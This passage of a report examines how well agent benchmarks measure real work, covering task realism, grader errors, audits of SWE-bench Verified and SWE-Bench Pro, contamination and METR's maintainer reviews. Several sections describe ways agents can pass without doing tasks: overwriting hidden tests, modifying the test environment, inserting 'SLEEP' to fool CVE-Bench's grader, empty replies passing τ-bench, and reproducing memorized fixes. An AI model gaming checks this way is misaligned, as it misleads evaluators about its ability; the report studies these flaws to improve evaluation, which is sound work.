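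The scores in the last row use different scales. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index count work that human graders judged at least as good as a professional's, while APEX-Agents counts tasks on which the agent met every criterion in a rubric. The gap between 74% and 4% also reflects longer projects and agents' weakness with images, video and 3D models. None of these numbers estimates the share of jobs that agents can do.

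### What a prepared task leaves out

All three benchmarks give the agent one written prompt and grade what it returns. Brand and Burnham contrast this with ordinary work, where people go back and forth to settle the goal, add requirements and give feedback. The APEX-Agents instructions tell the agent it can't ask for help or clarification. The agent can read the messages in which the consultants and their pretend customer worked out what the project was about, but it never has to hold such a conversation itself.

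The prompts also include much of the information that the agent would otherwise have to find or decide for itself. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to report a company's price-to-earnings ratio. The prompt names the financial model that contains the share price, gives the date of the file that contains the earnings and specifies two decimal places. An analyst might get a much shorter request and have to work out which of several share prices their boss meant.

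To test how much detailed prompts help, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing information such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work lower on the short versions than on the full ones. The model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

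However, experts had rated 89% of GDPval's original tasks as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment, because a manager's short note can be clear to an employee who has worked in the same office for years. The agent has only the note, so a benchmark builder has to write down what the employee would already know, which removes the agent's need to find it out.

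Tidy files have a similar effect. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the relevant material. This is fairly realistic for freelancers, whose clients usually send a package of material, but less so for office workers, who have years of old documents. APEX-Agents deliberately includes duplicates and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic the result is.

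None of the three includes the wider context of a company. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a price list. A real account manager might also know that the company has promised another hospital its lowest price, or plans to discontinue one of the products next month. A quote that ignored such facts could cause trouble even if it followed every instruction in the prompt.

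Even a perfect sample of core professional tasks would cover only part of a job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 finance professionals, consultants and lawyers before designing their benchmark. Respondents spent 47% of their working time on core activities, such as financial modelling or legal research, and 28% on meetings and communications. The rest went on administration, learning and unproductive time.

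Some newer benchmarks include parts of real work that earlier ones left out. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes earlier computer-use tasks as "mostly short and narrow" and replaces them with complete workflows, in which an agent carries information between applications while the environment changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments so that experience from one can help with later ones, as it would for a new employee.

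### From a company's requirement to a scored task

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, began with work that companies already wanted agents to do in their own business. Their method has four stages:

1. *Partner engagement.* The researchers look for companies whose paid work already involves agents and that are willing to share anonymised data.
2. *Requirement elicitation.* Over about a month of meetings and visits, they learn how the company works and agree on which part of a longer process to test. The company's experts supply or check a reference answer.
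3. *Task formalization.* The company puts each task into a standard package, which contains a written request, the raw files, settings such as a time limit, and a scoring script.
4. *Iterative validation.* The researchers and the company try the tasks on agents and revise them, usually three or four times.

The resulting benchmark has 94 tasks from seven companies in six fields. In one task, the agent reads 24 CVs for an internship and picks six people to interview. The scoring script compares the agent's choices with the company's actual shortlist. Some of the hiring criteria are easy to verify, such as a previous internship of more than three months, and others are vague, such as a passion for new technology. Lu and colleagues keep this vagueness because they think removing all of it would take away what makes the work hard.

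The tests also covered complete commercial products, since that is what companies use. Claude Code and Codex each come with their own scaffold. When both ran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code scored 64.41 out of 100 and Codex scored 53.45.

| Field (number of tasks) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources (11) | 35.91 | 32.18 |
| Finance and investment (22) | 70.35 | 45.99 |
| Procurement and operations (23) | 83.35 | 79.00 |
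| Software engineering (11) | 70.95 | 54.74 |
| Healthcare and life sciences (16) | 50.06 | 36.81 |
| Technology research (11) | 75.82 | 72.00 |

The difference between the two products' scores is unlikely to be due to luck. The researchers ran the Claude Code version three times and estimated the uncertainty in its overall score at about 1.8 points, although they didn't repeat the Codex runs. The difference is mostly in finance, software and healthcare, so the choice of product would matter to an investment firm but have little effect on a procurement department's results.

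APEX-Agents shows a similar effect. Brand and Burnham suspected that its large set of special-purpose tools was holding models back. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) later reported results on all 480 tasks, and every model tested scored higher with a command-line shell than without one. A benchmark therefore has to represent the agent's working conditions as well as the tasks.

The mix of tasks matters as well. If a company's work divides among fields in shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and the agent scores s₁, s₂ and so on in those fields, the score that fits the company is

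w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, with the shares adding up to 1.

AlphaEval's overall score weights its six fields equally. For a company whose agents would do 80% procurement and 20% human resources work, Claude Code's score would be 0.8 × 83.35 + 0.2 × 35.91, or about 74. With those weights reversed, the same agent would score about 45 on the same tasks. The work of seven companies can't determine the right weights for every other company, so another company may find the four-stage method more useful than AlphaEval's scores.

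### A business request turned into a test item

One of AlphaEval's partners, a clinical data company, first described its need as "converting Word documents to JSON", a plain-text format for structured data. Taken literally, this is a simple job that an agent could do by copying every heading and paragraph into labelled fields.

The meetings revealed that the task was much harder than a literal conversion of the documents, which would have been useless however neat it was. The documents concerned clinical trials, and the company needed output it could use to build electronic case report forms, which hold each patient's trial data. The agent would have to identify the phases of the trial, extract the rules for what triggers each step, match the information to the right fields on the forms and check that the result obeyed all the constraints.

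The researchers and the company then discussed whether to test the whole process or only the calculation of visit windows, the ranges of dates within which a patient may attend. AlphaEval has ten tasks that test only the calculation. In its published example, the agent receives the visit rules, already in JSON, and the date of a patient's screening visit. It must calculate the later visits, show its formulas and write all dates in a fixed format.

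Suppose the rules put the first treatment 14 days after screening, give or take three days, and the second treatment 21 days after the first. A patient screened on 1 March is due on 15 March but may come between 12 and 18 March. If she comes on 17 March, her second treatment moves from 5 April to 7 April. A script can check these dates, but calculating them is not trivial, because one wrong date makes every later one wrong. Lu and colleagues regard this calculation as the core reasoning challenge.

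But the test item begins after the conversion the company asked for. Someone has already understood the request, read the trial documents, found the rules and written them down correctly. An agent that would misread "21 days after the first treatment" as "21 days after screening" in the original document could still get full marks, because it never has to read that sentence. The item also doesn't test whether the agent would notice that two pages of the document contradict each other, or would ask the company which one to follow.

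A company could use a good score on this item to decide whether to let an agent calculate dates from rules its staff have checked, but it would need a different test before sending the agent a folder of Word documents.

### The case for self-contained tasks

Many benchmark builders would defend the narrower item because it makes agents easier to compare and failures easier to interpret. If two agents get the same complete instructions and files, any difference in their results beyond chance must come from the agents. If the request is vague, one agent may do better only because it guessed what the company wanted. When an agent gets a date wrong despite having all the rules, the developer knows where to look, but a wrong date at the end of the full process could come from any of several steps.

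Self-contained tasks are also easier to check for fairness. Vidgen and colleagues gave 96 of their tasks to experts who had not written or reviewed them. The experts did the work from scratch, which exposed minor faults in about 10% of the tasks, and the researchers corrected them. This check was possible because each world contained everything needed for the work. The researchers also turned off web search because websites change, and an agent tested in June might find different information from one tested in January. GDPval allows web access, and about 5% of its tasks now assume a date that has passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for an agent that can look up what happened.

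These are good reasons to use self-contained tasks, and the results are useful. They can show that an agent does a certain piece of work well once someone has prepared the inputs, that one complete system does it better than another, or that this year's agents do it better than last year's. A publisher that buys illustrations from freelancers already writes a brief for each job, so a test with a complete brief is close to the real job.

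The results don't show what share of an occupation an agent could take over. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score higher on the three benchmarks to be more useful in practice, mainly as assistants for separate tasks. They think that if agents reached very high scores, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as has happened with programmers.

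It is less clear whether a ranking of agents given complete instructions would hold when the instructions are incomplete. The agent that calculates best may not be the one that best works out what a client means. GDPval tested shorter prompts only on GPT-5, so its experiment can't show whether the ranking would change. Repeating the experiment with several agents, using the same tasks and graders, would show how much each agent depends on complete instructions and whether the ranking changes without them.

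## Does passing the test mean the task was done?

Even a benchmark made of realistic tasks gives a useful score only if agents pass the tasks they complete and fail the ones they don't. When the grader is a program, researchers can check this by having people examine the same work and comparing their verdicts with the program's.

False passes (bad work accepted) and false fails (good work rejected) move a score in opposite directions, so a grader can make many of both and still report the right average. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks:

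| | Agent A | Agent B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks really done | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| False fails | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| False passes | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tasks scored as passed | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The grader is wrong 30 times in 200, yet the average score is 55%, exactly the share of tasks that the agents completed. But the ranking is wrong, because A completed ten more tasks than B and scored ten points lower. This could happen if A often found good solutions that the grader's designer hadn't foreseen, while B often stopped as soon as the most obvious case worked. A believable average is therefore no evidence that a grader works, and an evaluator has to count each kind of error for each agent.

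### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for finding such errors. They based it on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks.

The checklist separates two conditions. A benchmark has *task validity* when agents can solve a task if and only if they have the ability it is meant to test. It has *outcome validity* when the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has done the task. An answer file that the agent can read breaks task validity, as does a dead website that makes a task impossible. A test that misses an important case breaks outcome validity.

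Under task validity, the checklist includes clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping agents away from the answers and writing an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. It also includes investigating odd results, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If a program searches for a phrase in the agent's answer, for example, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. A third part covers what builders should report about their benchmark's weaknesses.

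Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. They found faults in task validity in seven, faults in outcome validity in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten. They then ran experiments to measure the effect of individual faults. The table includes CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, which they used as a separate case study.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
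| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing is enough to pass some tasks | An agent that returns empty responses scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (website tasks) | Irrelevant extra text doesn't count against an answer, and empty replies can pass | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
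| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | A command in a log counts as a successful attack | Success rate 32.5 points too high |

The τ-bench fault comes from requests that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which make up 38% of the airline tasks. The agent should refuse these requests and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves it unchanged, so it scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of both kinds of validity, because an agent can pass without knowing anything about ticket rules, and because the grader scores a clear refusal and silence the same, though a customer would not consider them equally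 good. Sierra has since revised the benchmark, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* notes that τ³-bench fixes issues found in earlier versions.

The CVE-Bench fault shows how a reasonable-looking check can go wrong. In one type of attack, the attacker sends a database a question with an instruction to pause if the answer is yes, then learns the answer from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`. But a command can appear in the log even if the database never ran it, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query.

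The KernelBench and SWE-Lancer figures measure different things. The KernelBench figure comes from programs that agents wrote and that passed when they shouldn't have. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could score by attacking the grader, and it doesn't mean that any published score was obtained that way. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack that solved no tasks and scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It worked because the grader ran its tests inside an environment that the agent's patch could modify. An attack like this shows that the score can be manipulated, but measuring the error in an ordinary score requires studying ordinary runs.

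### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks. It selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

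The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details of the human contributor's solution that a correct patch didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other kinds of problems.

One flawed task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked that pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who added this feature wrote a new function named `get_annotation` as part of it, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the name isn't in the task description. An agent could write a good solution, call its function `read_annotation`, and fail because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams.

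A task from sympy has the other common flaw. A contributor fixed three separate issues with one function in a single pull request, and the tests cover all three. The task description covers only one, so models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

These flaws had survived an earlier review. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% in total. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. Predicting which valid solutions a test will reject is evidently hard from the test alone, and it gets easier once a strong model has produced dozens of attempts to examine.

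The audit also found that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training, a problem called contamination. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code and release notes are probably in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

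To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the task description word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points of any model's score came from memory.

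Contamination makes the flawed tests distort a ranking more. If no model knew the name `get_annotation`, nearly all of them would fail the pylint task and their order would hardly change. But models that have seen the fix can pass while equally capable models fail. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

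At the time of this first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks from the company Scale AI. Its builders also took their tasks and tests from the history of software projects. Within eight months, leading models went from passing 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to passing 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in three steps:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at the tasks. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
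2. AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles what an unclear request must mean. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This route identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the task description, the tests and the human solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. This route identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

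OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify, as in the pylint task. *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and an agent couldn't reasonably infer. *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

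Low test coverage is the only issue that mainly causes false passes, and the engineers and the agent review disagreed about it more than about any other. The engineers named it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. This may be partly because a false pass, unlike a false fail, leaves no error message to investigate, so the reviewer has to think of the case that nobody tested.

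OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

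OpenAI has an interest in these results, since it sells coding models and every false fail makes them look worse than they are. But it was retracting its own advice about a benchmark on which leading models had just reached 80%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as estimated, then a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about 10% of the benchmark, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to satisfy a bad test, and others may come from weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

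### Why the tests for one patch make a poor standard

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro share a weakness because both reuse tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. A contributor who fixes a bug adds a test to show colleagues that the fix works and to catch later changes that break it. The colleagues can read the patch, so the test doesn't have to detect every wrong solution or accept every right one. OpenAI adds that issues and pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the accepted code and the tests may not match.

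A test can be too strict because it depends on a choice the contributor happened to make, such as a function's name, and the same test can be too lenient because it omits a check that the contributor's own patch made seem unnecessary. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lenient test from Django, where the task was to change how the software passes a database password to another program. The human fix first converts the password to text, because the receiving function accepts only text. The project's test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 agent patches pass even though they leave out the conversion.

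Yu and colleagues used a language model to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for code that the human fix affects but the original tests never run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, along with new tests to catch them. The 30 top-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

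Some rejected patches may be correct, because the model that wrote the new tests also worked from the human fix. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which the new tests had copied some peculiarity of that fix, and corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. Even the password example is debatable, because their summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. An engineer could object that the new test enforces an unstated requirement, which is the fault OpenAI found in the old tests.

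This is a general problem with adding tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that if an agent's patches stay the same and each must pass every test, extra tests can only reduce the number of accepted patches. The extra tests remove false passes and may create false fails.

Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. PatchDiff ran all the available developer tests, not just the files that SWE-bench uses, and 68 of the patches failed. It then generated inputs to compare the behavior of each agent's patch with that of the human patch, which exposed suspicious differences in 260 patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. An issue often doesn't specify what should happen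 in an unusual case, and then no test can settle whether a patch resolves it, let alone whether the project's maintainers would accept the code.

The same two faults can occur in tests written specially for a benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit method that looks for requirements that appear only in the tests and for tests that reject behaviour the instructions allow. Its developers tried the method on 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench.

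### How rule-based graders score web agents

Web agents search, shop and fill in forms in a browser, and benchmarks usually grade them with rules written for each task. A rule may look for a phrase in the agent's answer, check the address of the final page or inspect a record. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules with human judgement on 1,302 runs by agents based on four models, using tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from the runs and decided whether the agent had achieved the goal. A second person also reviewed some of the runs and agreed with the first reviewer 89.3% of the time.

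The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes the rules gave, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name by itself.

The errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the experts judged that the GPT-4o agent had succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The official rules scored them at 25.6% and 29.5%, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead. The order also reversed on WorkArena++, a set of longer office tasks.

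This result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that WebArena's scores are too high. Some of WebArena's rules demand an exact phrase and reject good answers that lack it, while others only search for a phrase and accept bad answers that contain it. Lù and colleagues measured the combined effect on real runs and found that false fails outweighed false passes.

The experts were researchers who work on web agents. Their verdicts are good evidence of whether an agent did what the instruction asked, but weaker evidence of whether an ordinary user would have been satisfied. The agents date from early 2025, and newer ones may phrase their answers differently and so fail the same rules more or less often.

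### Do the audits exaggerate the problem?

A benchmark's builders could reply that auditors pick tasks that are likely to have faults. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because o3 kept failing them, and a test that rejects good patches can make a model fail. Wu and colleagues make this point and conclude that the audit helps show how tests go wrong but can't show how often they do so across the whole benchmark.

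The objection is right about the 59.4%, but the audit still sets a minimum for the whole benchmark. If 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks are flawed, that is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, even if the other 362 are perfect. The problem therefore appears larger than the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% mentioned in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, although the two organisations may have counted different things as errors. The audit provides much less evidence about false passes because it left out the tasks that o3 solved every time, and weak tests are likely to be common among those.

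The two SWE-Bench Pro percentages have a better denominator, all 731 public tasks, because the filter screened the whole benchmark before anyone looked more closely. They are too low if the filter missed broken tasks and too high if the reviewers were too strict. They also measure how many tasks are flawed, which is different from how many verdicts are wrong, since a patch that works will still correctly pass weak tests.

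The most direct evidence of how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests give wrong verdicts comes from Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, collected three attempts from each of ten model configurations and had a language model judge every patch. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Because the tasks were drawn at random, these rates can be used as estimates for each full benchmark, but they are rough because the sample was only 30 tasks. Datacurve also benefits from the comparison, and the language model may have misjudged some patches.

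Even with a random sample, a percentage means little until the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The results from Lù and colleagues are detailed enough to show this. If their four agents have equal weight, the published rates for WebArena imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 runs:

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: pass | 206 | 55 | 261 |
| Rules: fail | 177 | 562 | 739 |
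| Total | 383 | 617 | 1,000 |

The rules rejected 177 of 383 successful runs, or 46%. Those 177 runs are 24% of all the runs the rules failed. The rules also passed 55 unsuccessful runs, which are 9% of all unsuccessful runs and 21% of all passes. Accurate error rates for the same grader therefore range from 9% to 46%, depending on which error is counted and which group of runs is the denominator.

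In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed the runs, and two groups of people also reviewed 104 of them. Of the 150 verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task, and in 4.7%, the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. The rate of wrong verdicts for WebArena was 21.7%, close to the 24% in the table, which isn't surprising because Dong and colleagues drew their WebArena runs from the same collection. They point out that a sample of failures can't show how many successes were false.

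Grader quality also varied widely in their sample. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, where a program checks records and fields in a business system. Lù and colleagues found that every WorkArena pass was correct too. An engineer's check can be very accurate when the task is to enter the right values in the right fields. Such checks are less reliable for free-text answers, websites that change, and software that can be written in many ways.

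Yu and colleagues instead started with every passing patch from 30 agents, so their 20% is a share of all those patches and doesn't depend on picking out suspicious cases. It doesn't measure how many good patches the original tests rejected.

To estimate both of the test's error rates for a particular agent, an evaluator can have people judge a random sample of the agent's passes and another of its fails, without seeing the test's verdicts. The evaluator can then use the two rates to correct the agent's score. The judges will sometimes disagree. In an older study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 automatically generated patches, with five judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

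## Would practitioners accept work that passes?

The people who maintain a project's code may reject a patch even if it fixes the reported bug and passes a sound test. Researchers can measure how often this happens in open-source software, because each project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the main code.

### Four maintainers review agents' patches

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR is a pull request), by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. The researchers recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample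 was not unusually hard or easy.

The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The oldest of these models dates from mid-2024 and the newest from the second half of 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, plus 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

The researchers put each patch into a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time, so that the review would resemble ordinary work. Maintainers knew people had written some of the patches but not which ones. The blinding wasn't perfect, since agents' code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch the project had merged. For each patch, maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

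METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones, and it removed debugging files the agents had left behind. Both decisions favoured the agents. In the main analysis, a patch counts as accepted only if it passed SWE-bench's tests and a maintainer then accepted it.

### Why maintainers rejected a third of the human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR attributes this to subjectivity in code review. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there. Their disagreements with the original decisions were mostly about finishing touches. In ordinary review, a request for changes starts a conversation, but in this study it counted as a rejection.

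A raw acceptance rate therefore penalises agents for strictness that people face too. METR corrects for this by dividing by the human rate:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance of the agent's patches ÷ acceptance of human patches.

Maintainers accept 68% of the human patches, so if they accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 34% ÷ 68%, or 50%. The test scores don't have to be adjusted this way because all the human patches pass the tests.

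Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These gaps imply that, of every 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23, or about 34 after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed, or about 40% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

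The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than its existence. Because the sample has only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be about 16 to 30 points.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers never accept bad patches. Suppose they accept 68% of an agent's good patches and 10% of its bad ones. If they accept 34% overall, the share of good patches, q, satisfies 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34, so q is about 41%. Dividing 34% by 68% gives 50%, which overstates the share of good patches.

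### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the reasons for rejection into three main groups. Some patches didn't correctly resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false passes, which better tests might have caught. Only the third reason clearly concerns the difference between doing the stated task and satisfying a practitioner.

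The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality where the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

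Some of these objections concerned more than the last few details. METR repeated the analysis and counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The adjusted scores were still about half the test scores.

METR also used both verdicts to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

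| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the exact order in the last column is not very reliable. But the change in GPT-5's position fits its record on code quality, and such a change matters to someone who only wants a benchmark to rank models.

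### Is the gap growing?

If agents improve faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers, benchmark scores will become more misleading each year. METR found some sign of this, with test scores rising 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5 points). The difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and the results are inconsistent across projects.

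| Project | Maintainers | Average gap (points) | Yearly growth of the gap (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 4 | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |

For scikit-learn, the estimate is in the opposite direction. The trend also comes from a straight line fitted to only five models. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that led the field when they were released, the estimated growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are compatible with a gap that is widening, steady or closing.

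The average gap, by contrast, is clear in all three projects. It is more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference may reflect that person's strictness rather than the project's standards.

### An earlier comparison with whole-work review

METR had tried a smaller version of this in its *Research Update* (August 2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, which it had included in a trial of developers' productivity. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR compared the results of the human contributors' tests with its staff's review of the whole submission.

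In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes isn't split. The human contributor's 26 tests check, for instance, that the first three characters of "hello" are "hel" and that a family emoji stays whole. They don't check whether the agent documented the function or wrote tests of its own, both of which the project expects.

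The agent passed the human tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online, then reviewed 15 submissions, one per task. They judged none ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 submissions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or type hint problems, and two had other quality problems. One didn't implement the core function correctly. Apart from core function errors, passing submissions had about as many problems as failing ones, though four is a very small sample.

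The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so an unfinished submission could still save time. METR calls these estimates very rough.

The 2025 drop from 38% to zero isn't directly comparable with the 2026 result, though it looks worse. The human solutions in the 2025 tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, weren't maintainers of the projects, and weren't given human patches to review blind, which would have shown how strict they were.

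### Was the comparison fair to the agents?

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only one round of comments, and METR explicitly doesn't claim that agents can't produce work that maintainers would accept. But METR's acceptance rates and Epoch AI's test scores both describe first drafts, so anyone who reads a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of issues" still overestimates what the agent delivers before somebody spends time on it.

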